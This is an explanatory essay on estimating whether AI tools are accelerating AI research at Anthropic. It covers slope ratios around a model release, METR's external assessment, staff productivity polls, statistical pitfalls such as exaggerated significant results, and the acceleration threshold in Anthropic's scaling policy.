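Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. The ratio also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If points became easier to earn at higher scores, the slope would steepen even if the pace of research stayed the same.

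A single large win can look like a faster pace for a long time. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months and normally gains 15 points a year. One discovery then adds 5 points to every later model, and the old pace resumes. The table compares this lab with one whose pace has doubled, using a line fitted to the later releases that starts from the old trend at the breakpoint.

| Models since the breakpoint | One jump of 5 points | Pace doubles |
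|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0x | 2.0x |
| 3 | 1.9x | 2.0x |
| 6 | 1.5x | 2.0x |
| 12 | 1.2x | 2.0x |

After six months the two labs look almost identical. The jump affects the ratio less as later models arrive, but after two years it still looks like a 1.2x speedup.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, Anthropic acknowledges that the gains were above its previous trend. Forecasting AI Futures' blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's slopes for two possible breakpoints.

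| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

Moving the breakpoint by one model more than doubles the ratio. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the slope of 67.4 covers only two months, a gain of about 11 points. Forecasting AI Futures read a gain of about 8 points off Anthropic's graph, which would make the ratio about 3x. Because the period is so short, each extra point in Mythos Preview's score raises the ratio by about 0.4.

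The release date matters just as much. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been about 2.1x. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the release date depended partly on how long the company took to test the model and decide what to do with it.

Anthropic attributed the bend to human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. It also argued that any AI contribution would have come from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that AI had not compressed two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of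 this than it had been for any earlier model.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to the argument about earlier models on the grounds that if weaker models had already accelerated research a great deal, a stronger one should accelerate it more. The interviews are better evidence, although they might miss indirect help, such as routine coding that left researchers more time for the important idea. If Anthropic's account is right, the bend came from a large advance made by people, which a slope ratio can't distinguish from a speedup.

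The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits that account. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and its score was back on the old trend. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Mythos Preview arrived too late to help build Opus 4.7 and may also belong to a new class of larger models. If so, the 4.28x mostly reflects one unusual model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more to work with when it assessed Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Besides benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company gave it:

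- training compute in each of several areas
- past data on how efficiently Anthropic used compute and training data
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- lines of code, pull requests and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys of how much AI helped each team
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the two organisations agreed beforehand to exclude some topics from the interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

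The unreleased models matter because a company's public releases can lag behind its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

The main result in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x.

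METR's overall judgement is more cautious. Most of the project staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and the team had internal disagreements. The judgement applies only to *well-specified tasks*, which a program or a language model can grade.

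METR also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes played a large role when it began in late 2025. The speedup counts only the contribution of AI tools, so if the pace is 1.9x and AI caused just over half of the extra 0.9, the speedup is about 1.45x. If the pace is 1.3x, the same share gives a speedup of about 1.15x.

METR ruled out one other explanation, faster growth in training compute, and found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. It did not calculate the AI share with a formula that outsiders can repeat. Steady growth in compute was already part of the old slope, so it can't explain the bend. A sudden increase could, but METR is confident that none occurred. Its published statement covers only training compute, not compute for experiments, which is a separate input to research.

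Anthropic's own estimates were close to this. In its public August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

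Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder quoted at the start, said the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to move faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks (ETV Bharat). METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

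### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 1.5x to 2.8x is wide, but all of it is well above 1x, so the rise in AECI scores is hard to dismiss as ordinary scatter around a single straight line. The interval extends further above 1.9x than below it, which is normal for a ratio, because a small decrease in the denominator raises the result by more than an equal increase lowers it.

An interval based on the scatter of models around two lines assumes that each model adds independent information. Models from one lab share code, data and methods, so they form a cluster, like the researchers on a team. A discussion post in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points in score. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model. If the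 errors of two such models had a correlation of 0.8, the earlier design effect formula would count the pair as 1.1 models.

Discoveries also carry over from one model to the next. Suppose the old pace of 15 points a year came from large wins worth 5 points each, arriving at random, on average three times a year. Luck alone would then double the pace, with six or more wins, in about one year out of 12. If progress came instead from an average of 15 wins a year worth 1 point each, luck would double the pace less than once in 2,000 years. In both cases the models' scores might lie close to a straight line within the year, so their scatter would not show whether the lab's progress came from large or small wins.

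The choice of breakpoint adds more uncertainty, because an analyst who places the break where the graph seems to bend will find a bend more often than one who fixes the date in advance. The estimate also depends on the earlier slope, and METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons its estimate could be too high. dprkay puts the recent pace at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break. If a normal pace for Anthropic in 2023–2025 would have been 20, the ratio of recent to normal pace would be 1.45x.

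Above all, the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about what would have happened without AI tools. Anthropic is one lab, and nobody can observe it over the same year without them. Other labs are a poor control group because they use AI tools too, so comparing Anthropic with them would hide any speedup they had in common.

### Other explanations for the bend

The most direct challenge comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that began in 2024 and now covers METR's findings. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's slope on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's slope did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each lab had one doubling, so Anthropic's may be the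 same improvement a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, since the agents of 2024 were too weak.

This explanation predicts that Anthropic's slope will stay at its new level, as OpenAI's did for a time. If AI tools are the cause, the slope should keep rising as the tools improve. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which supports the AI-tools explanation, but it could not publish enough evidence for others to judge. Both explanations may be partly right, since METR already gives other causes a large role in late 2025.

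Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have produced a jump, and the slope may have changed less than it seems. dprkay asked an AI model to redraw METR's graph with different lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. If the slope changes ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to learn to use it, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one. These fits are rough and have no intervals, but they reduce the estimated change in slope without eliminating it. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

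Hiring may explain part of the rest. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. By the formula above, doubling the researchers without adding compute would raise the pace by about 1.5x. But if Anthropic had been hiring at that rate all along, the earlier trend already included that growth, and only faster hiring could steepen it. Another researcher favoured a different cause, unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

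AECI itself may exaggerate progress because it favours checkable tasks, which are also the easiest for AI to improve at through practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of real research tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. His evidence includes little or no Anthropic data. It also doesn't show whether progress on real tasks was accelerating, because growth can be slower than predicted and still accelerate.

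### The case for a real speedup

The strongest public reason to believe METR is that the bend persisted. The effect of a single jump on the estimate should fade as new models arrive, as in the earlier table. Instead, the estimate rose from about 1.7x in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models to about 1.9x when METR included the newest internal models, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be consistent with Mythos Preview being a one-time step, but argues that the internal models rule this out. The new models are few and closely related, so the rise could be chance, but it is still evidence against a jump that has already ended.

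METR's team did not initially expect a large acceleration. It reasoned that because progress has diminishing returns and depends heavily on compute, doubling the pace would require a remarkable increase in some other input. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. People who change their minds against their expectations are less likely to be engaging in wishful thinking. But METR's staff were reading evidence that Anthropic had chosen to share, and they worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers.

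Several other signs point the same way, including Anthropic's private estimate, the interviews and Kwa's estimate from code. They would be more convincing if they were independent, but all of them describe one company, and many come from the same people, who could share a mistaken impression of their own speed.

METR might also have underestimated the pace. AECI has sometimes risen less than the models' real-world usefulness, and AI is automating more research tasks each month. The public therefore has good reason to think that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. The evidence on how much of this speedup comes from AI tools is weaker, and its most informative parts are redacted.

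### Asking the staff

Staff know things about their work that no benchmark measures, such as whether an agent saved them a week. But Anthropic's surveys show how hard it is to turn this knowledge into an estimate of the speedup. Its February 2026 risk report included an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the number of respondents, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also cited its earlier finding that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions, as the developers in its 2025 trial did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the public report included only a summary of the survey.

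An invented survey shows the problem with few respondents. A lab asks 16 researchers how many times more productive AI makes them. Two answer 1.3x, four answer 1.5x, five answer 2x, two answer 2.5x, and the other three answer 3x, 5x and 8x.

| Summary | All 16 answers | Without the 8x answer | With 20x instead of 8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5x | 2.1x | 3.2x |
| Geometric mean | 2.1x | 2.0x | 2.3x |
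| Median | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x |

Two people's answers make up a third of the total, and if one person answered 20x instead of 8x, the mean would rise from 2.5x to 3.2x. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 1.6x to 3.4x. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, is steadier because answers of 4x and 0.25x cancel out. But it gives less weight to a researcher who really is eight times as productive, a weakness it shares with the mean of logarithms in a team trial.

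Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean was about 4x. Forecasting AI Futures reports that the survey was an informal, voluntary poll on the company's Slack. It had 130 responses and offered only fixed options. The question included 1.25x as an example, which could have pulled answers towards it. Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to produce reliable figures.

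With 130 answers, chance adds little error. If the logarithms of the answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval would be about 3.5x to 4.6x. Bias in who chose to answer matters more. Suppose half the staff would answer 6x and the other half 1.5x, for a geometric mean of 3x. If those who would answer 6x were three times as likely to respond, the poll's geometric mean would be 4.2x, and adding more volunteers would not correct the bias.

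People may also have answered different questions. Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings of "4x more productive". It could mean that AI tools help as much as having the same staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as much as having four times as many staff. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The same AI tools can give different speedup figures depending on how the speedup is defined. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work, and AI makes her coding ten times as fast. She still codes for 20 hours but writes ten times as much. Without AI, this week's work would take 220 hours instead of 40, so she could honestly report a 5.5x speedup. But her old week's work would now take 22 hours, a speedup of only 1.8x. In the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa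 used, with half her time on coding, her output rises 3.2x.

Even a correct answer about people is not a speedup for the whole lab. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect:

overall progress = 2/3 × (labour speedup)^0.55 + 1/3

This assumes that compute for experiments stays the same. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Its own low-confidence guess for the labour speedup in spring 2026 was 1.55x, not 4x.

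| Labour speedup | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| 12x | 1.7x | 2.9x | 4.1x |

Anthropic also concluded that a 4x gain in productivity meant a speedup of less than 2x in overall progress. But it estimated that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times the reported gain, or about 40x, while Redwood Research estimates about 5x. To get 40x from Redwood's formula, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, which would mean that faster researchers barely help without more compute. Redwood suspects that Anthropic may not have taken the survey figure literally, and it criticised the company for publishing a number without explaining what it meant.

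The Indian Express reports that by the time of METR's autumn assessment, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers again came from informal Slack polls, along with interviews. Taken literally, the 12x figure would imply overall progress of about 2.9x, near the top of the range METR considered possible. Applied in reverse, the formula implies a labour speedup of about 4.7x if AI caused all of the 1.9x increase in benchmark growth, and about 2.6x if it caused half. The lower figure is close to Kwa's estimate from merged code.

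Even if staff misjudge their productivity in surveys, a rise in their answers may still be informative. If they always overstated it by the same factor, a doubling in their answers would be a real doubling. But staff were also doing different work by the later survey, and their answers get larger as they do more work that they would never have attempted by hand.

Redwood Research proposes publishing the exact survey question and how long staff spent answering it. It would rather survey staff who have thought carefully about what the terms mean than a representative sample, and would ideally have an outside organisation ask the question. A lab could also check its staff's estimates with a task trial like METR's.

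## How noise gets reported as acceleration, and real acceleration missed

A small trial can mislead a lab even if it is run correctly. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a statistically significant result can be wrong. In a *sign error* (Type S), the estimate points in the wrong direction, so tools that help appear to do harm. In a *magnitude error* (Type M), the estimate is too large. They measure magnitude error with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

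Suppose the tools in the 40-team trial give a true speedup of 1.2x. The logarithm of 1.2 is 0.18, which is only 0.7 times the standard error of 0.25, so the lab finds a significant effect about 10% of the time. When it does, the estimate is at least 1.67x, the trial's threshold for significance, and the lab reports a 90% gain on average when the true gain is 20%.

The table applies Gelman and Carlin's method to four true speedups. The exaggeration ratios are for logarithms.

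| True speedup | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate of a speedup | Exaggeration ratio | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 6% | 1.9x | 6.6 | 16% |
| 1.2x | 10% | 1.9x | 3.5 | 4% |
| 1.5x | 35% | 2.0x | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| 2x | 76% | 2.2x | 1.2 | Almost none |

The average significant estimate is nearly the same whether the true speedup is 1.1x or 1.5x, so the lab can learn little about the size of the speedup from an estimate of 1.9x. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%. This trial has 50% power at a true speedup of about 1.67x and 10% power at about 1.2x.

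In a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents appeared to have more daughters. Girls made up 56% of their first children, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). But other research on births has rarely found differences of more than about one percentage point. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the size of the difference eightfold on average.

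This calculation needs an estimate of the true effect from outside the study. If the lab puts its own measured speedup of 1.9x into the power formula, the trial seems to have had about 70% power, and the result looks trustworthy. But if the true speedup is 1.2x, the power was 10%. A lab could take the estimate from other trials, such as METR's second experiment with individual developers, although those measure something narrower.

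Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he would not typically use these measures himself because they still depend on statistical significance. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues for testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. To show a speedup greater than 1.2x with a one-sided 5% test, the lab would need an estimate of at least 1.84x. A lab with a true 1.2x speedup would pass 5% of the time, and one with a true 2x speedup would pass 63% of the time. This test is better than a test against zero for a lab that already expects its tools to help a little.

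### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

The false-positive rate of 5% applies to one test. If the tools do nothing and the lab tests ten independent measures, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, and the chance of at least one significant speedup is 22%. A lab's measures usually overlap, which lowers these chances. If every two measures have a correlation of 0.5, the 40% falls to about 29%. The lab could limit the overall rate to 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.005 for each measure, but its minimum detectable speedup would then rise from 2.1x to 2.6x.

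The lab can also choose when to look. If it checks its results every quarter and stops at the first significant one, the false-positive rate over four quarters is about 13%. Choosing a good year to report has a similar effect. The lab described earlier, which averages three large wins a year, has a one-in-12 chance each year of seeming to double its pace by luck. Over three years, the chance of this happening at least once is 23%, and higher if the analyst can start the year in any month.

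Picking the breakpoint of a trend line after seeing the graph is the same kind of choice, as the slopes around Claude Mythos Preview showed.

The choice of outcome can matter even more. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code per contributor as in 2021–2024. In its November filing for a share sale, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level per engineer (Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). The baselines differ, and the definitions may too, so the two numbers don't show how much the volume grew in between. Kwa's rough formula would convert the first into a 1.8x speedup of overall progress and the second into 2.8x.

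Labs can also credit a lucky win to the tools the winning team happened to use. With the spread in the example, the best of 40 teams typically produces about 5.6 times as much as the median team. If half the teams use AI agents heavily and the agents have no effect, the best team will be a heavy user half the time, and its members will probably have a convincing story about how the agents helped. If every team uses agents, the best team always will too. The lab may then copy the winner's methods and be disappointed. With a correlation of 0.3 between one year's log output and the next, the winning team itself will produce only about 1.7 times the median the following year.

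### Paying for noise

Statistical training would fix some of this, but people may also have reasons to prefer noisy tests. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) studies this problem at Amazon, where product teams run A/B tests and the owner of each part of the site decides which features to launch. If the owner rewards a team for the measured gain of its launched features, the team gets credit for good luck as well as good ideas.

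Suppose a feature does nothing, and the owner launches any feature with a measured gain above 1%. In Kessler's model, a test with a standard error of 0.5 points gives the team an average credit of 0.027 points, because the measured gain occasionally exceeds 1% by luck. With a standard error of 1 point, the average credit is 0.24 points, nine times as much. A team can double its standard error by splitting the same users among four times as many tests, and would then get about 36 times as much total credit for features that do nothing.

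Kessler proves that, under this kind of scoring, the owner would prefer the team to run somewhat fewer, more precise tests of more ambitious ideas. As the cost of a test falls towards zero, the team moves towards running as many tests as possible, on the least ambitious ideas and with almost no precision. Kessler expects AI to make the problem worse because it reduces the cost of testing.

His solution is to score teams by the *posterior mean*, an estimate that moves the measured gain towards the average gain of similar features:

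score = average gain + σ² / (σ² + τ²) × (measured gain − average gain)

σ is the standard deviation of the true gains, and τ is the standard error of the test. A noisy test has a large τ, so its result gets little weight. If launching a feature costs the owner nothing, the team and the owner now want the same thing.

In 2024 one part of Amazon's site switched to this kind of scoring. Kessler compared September to January before the change with the same months after it. Teams ran about 15% fewer tests, and the typical standard error fell by more than 30%. He estimates that the spread of true gains also increased, which suggests that teams were trying bolder ideas. Launches fell by more than half, but the estimated value of testing rose by about 60%. Another part of the site kept the old scoring, and teams there ran more tests with hardly any change in precision. The owner changed the launch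 rules at the same time as the scoring, so Kessler can't tell how much each contributed.

Liu and colleagues approach the same problem through pay. Suppose a test costs an engineer $200 of effort, a worthless feature has a 2.5% chance of passing, and a good one has a 50% chance. With a bonus of $4,000 per launch, testing a worthless feature earns the engineer $100 on average and testing a good one earns $2,000, so the engineer tests only the good one. If AI tools reduce the effort to $40, the engineer gains by testing the worthless feature too.

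An obvious alternative is to pay engineers a share of what a feature turns out to be worth in the long run. The difficulty is that a company can charge an engineer only so much for a feature that does harm, so the engineer keeps a share of the gains but bears only part of the losses. Liu and colleagues calculate which mixture of bonus and share guarantees the company the largest fraction of the profit it could make if it knew everything the engineer knows. The answer depends on what an ordinary feature is worth:

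- If it is worth nothing, a launch bonus alone is best, however little the company can charge for failures.
- If it has positive value and the company can charge a moderate amount, the best contract combines a bonus with a share.
- If it has positive value and the company can charge very little, no contract of this kind guarantees the company anything.

In an AI lab, the equivalent of a launch is including a research change in the next large training run. The lab could apply both papers by discounting noisy small-scale gains and holding back part of the credit until the large run finishes. Both models assume that test noise follows a bell curve, which holds for tests on millions of users but is doubtful for a handful of training runs.

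### When a real speedup goes unnoticed

The same trial also misses real speedups. If the tools make every team 1.5 times as productive, the lab gets no significant result about 65% of the time. With the nine-month lags discussed earlier, it would miss even a doubling of productivity about 70% of the time. A before-and-after comparison of the whole lab does a little better, but would miss a 1.5x speedup about half the time.

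A statement that the lab "found no significant speedup" is therefore weak reassurance. Suppose someone initially thinks the tools are equally likely to do nothing or to give a 1.5x speedup. The trial finds no significant speedup 95% of the time if the tools do nothing and 65% of the time if they give a 1.5x speedup. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a 1.5x speedup only from 50% to 41%, whereas a significant speedup would have raised it to 93%.

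Even if the estimate is exactly 1x, the confidence interval runs from 0.6x to 1.67x. To rule out a 1.5x speedup, the lab would need an estimate below 0.9x, meaning that the teams with tools did worse than the teams without them. If the tools had no effect, the lab would get such an estimate only about 35% of the time.

A lab that preferred not to find a speedup could also choose a measure that failed to show one. With ten independent measures and 76% power for each, there is a 94% chance that at least one would miss a true 2x speedup. The lab could also run a smaller trial, end it before the slow projects finish, or report the result of a strict test without stating the test's power. The lab could do any of this without being dishonest, because each choice can look like caution.

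Companies seem to miss accelerations. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites a TechCrunch article. METR similarly concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

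These errors matter most when a company has promised to act at a certain speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the latter, two things must be true:

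- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, compute or general productivity, so that the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

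Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, so "effective" compute grows 9x a year, and doubling that rate would mean 81x a year. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress.

The policy gives no significance level and no formula for estimating the rates. Its comparison with the *fastest* earlier rate also tends to understate a speedup. Suppose the true baseline is 15 points a year on a capability index, and the lab has five separate estimates of it, each with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five will be about 18.5 on average. A lab that had really doubled its pace to 30 points a year would calculate a ratio of about 1.6x and conclude that it had not reached the threshold.

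In its amended filing, dated 2 November according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News reports that the company also said it had not found that any current model exceeds the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version. She thinks METR's two main findings, the doubled pace and AI's part in it, satisfy both conditions.

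Cotra also works out what such a doubling would require of researchers. In Anthropic's example, if compute still grows 3x a year, algorithms have to improve 27x to reach 81x, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate. She then assumes that research labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, so speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour, or roughly 4x to 9x. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Her rough total, which she calls very uncertain, is 10x. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but the polls are unreliable, so the agreement is weak support.

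Cotra's case is strongest on attribution, because the policy requires only a plausible link to automation. It is weaker on the rate, because METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x is too wide to distinguish a pace just below double from one just above it. METR's baseline period may also not be Anthropic's fastest. But the policy covers a doubling that the company observes *or expects*, and a company that tells investors it may cross the threshold imminently is already close to expecting one. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends mostly on how it interprets the policy.

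### Who pays for each error

If it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log its AI development comprehensively with automated checks for threats, and systematically test its models' behaviour. If it also had a clear lead over competitors, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. A false alarm would bring on this expensive work, and possibly the delay, too early. If Anthropic missed a real acceleration, most of the harm would fall on other people.

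| Who is affected | False alarm | Missed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Pays for protections and outside review before it needs them; may delay a model | Keeps to its schedule, but has less time to prepare |
| Safety and security staff | Work to the wrong deadline, and colleagues may ignore their next warning | Have months less than they planned to build and test protections |
| Investors | May pay for productivity that does not exist | May underestimate both the company's growth and its risks |
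| The public | Waits longer for useful products | Faces more capable systems whose protections are not ready |

How sure a lab should be before it acts depends on how harmful a miss would be compared with a false alarm. If a miss does four times as much harm, the lab should act once the probability of a real acceleration reaches 20%. If the company bears only a quarter of the harm from a miss but all of the harm from a false alarm, acting is in its own interest only above 50%. The usual 5% significance test does not account for these harms, and a lab that waited for a significant result would in effect be treating false alarms as much the worse error.

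A delay in detecting acceleration matters more when progress is fast. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 3x in six months at the old rate and 9x at the doubled rate. Cotra thinks the acceleration could also compound, and that extrapolating it naively would give superintelligence within a year. An index of benchmark scores can't come close to establishing that, but even a small chance of it would make missing a real acceleration more serious.

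Anthropic has conflicting incentives when it estimates the speedup, because a high figure helps with its share sale and a low one avoids the threshold. Business Standard reports that in its filing, Anthropic described Claude's help in building its successors to investors as a source of "continuously accelerating" development and a stronger competitive position, but also as a considerable safety risk. Outsiders cannot easily tell which incentive had more influence on a published figure.

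### Reporting practices tried on the 40-team lab

Before the trial, the 40-team lab could commit to comparing the average logarithm of output in the two groups at month 12. If the tools do nothing, this cuts the chance of a false finding to 5%, from 40% with ten independent measures. It doesn't reduce exaggeration, because the trial is no larger. If the true speedup is 1.2x, a significant estimate will still average 1.9x. For a before-and-after measure, the lab has to name the breakpoint before it sees the scores, and it may name the wrong one. If it chooses January but staff start using the tools in April, a true doubling will look like 1.75x over the first year. Gelman and Carlin point out that nobody can plan every useful analysis in advance, so the lab should be free to run others if it labels them as unplanned.

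Publishing the minimum detectable speedup beside a null result guards against the opposite error, taking the result as evidence that the tools do nothing. A lab could write "No significant speedup; this trial could reliably detect only 2.1x or more," or 3.4x with nine-month lags. The lab has to calculate this figure from the spread it assumed before the trial. Power calculated from the observed estimate is low for every null result, and Gelman and Carlin note that researchers often use such calculations to explain away results they don't like. The lab should also report the confidence interval, such as 0.6x to 1.67x, so readers can see which speedups remain possible.

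Reporting the results of every reasonable analysis helps readers spot a selectively reported one. Suppose a lab could use any of three outcomes and four end dates, keep or drop teams with no output, and keep or drop its largest team, for a total of 48 analyses. If the lab announces a speedup of 1.9x and the other 47 estimates are mostly between 1.1x and 1.3x, readers can see that the headline came from an unusual choice. But all 48 analyses use the same random assignment of teams. If chance put the strongest teams in the group with AI tools, most of the analyses will agree on an estimate that is too high. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than a second trial.

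The lab can also shrink its estimate toward the speedup it expected before the trial, using the same formula as Kessler but with logarithms. If it expected about 1.2x, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, an estimate of 1.9x becomes 1.6x. A much more confident lab, with a standard deviation of 0.15, would get 1.35x, and a much less confident one, with 0.6, would get 1.8x. Shrinking reduces false alarms, but it also makes real accelerations look smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a lab whose true speedup is 2x would report about 1.6x on average.

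Amazon can use its many past tests to estimate how much to shrink a result. Kessler reports that it still got this wrong for years because it assumed implausibly large variation in true gains, which left the adjusted figures almost the same as the raw ones. A lab with a single trial of AI tools has to rely on judgement to choose its prior, so it should give that choice to someone with no stake in the result. It should also publish the raw estimate and the prior alongside the shrunken estimate.

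These practices do little good unless outsiders can check that the lab followed them. Under its policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers a version of its risk report with only legally necessary redactions, and they publish their views on its reasoning and on what it removed from the public version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. But the policy requires this review only when the report is significantly redacted and covers models that Anthropic has concluded are over the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic fails to detect an acceleration, the policy therefore doesn't require the review that might have found it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports when the threshold had not been crossed.

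Giving reviewers access also doesn't guarantee that readers can judge the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. But commercial secrecy need not prevent a lab from publishing the data from a team trial. The data would fit in a table of 40 rows, one per team, with columns for the team's group, last year's output and this year's output. If the lab subtracted the same constant from the logarithm of every output, the table would hide how much progress the lab had made, but outsiders could still repeat every comparison between the two groups.
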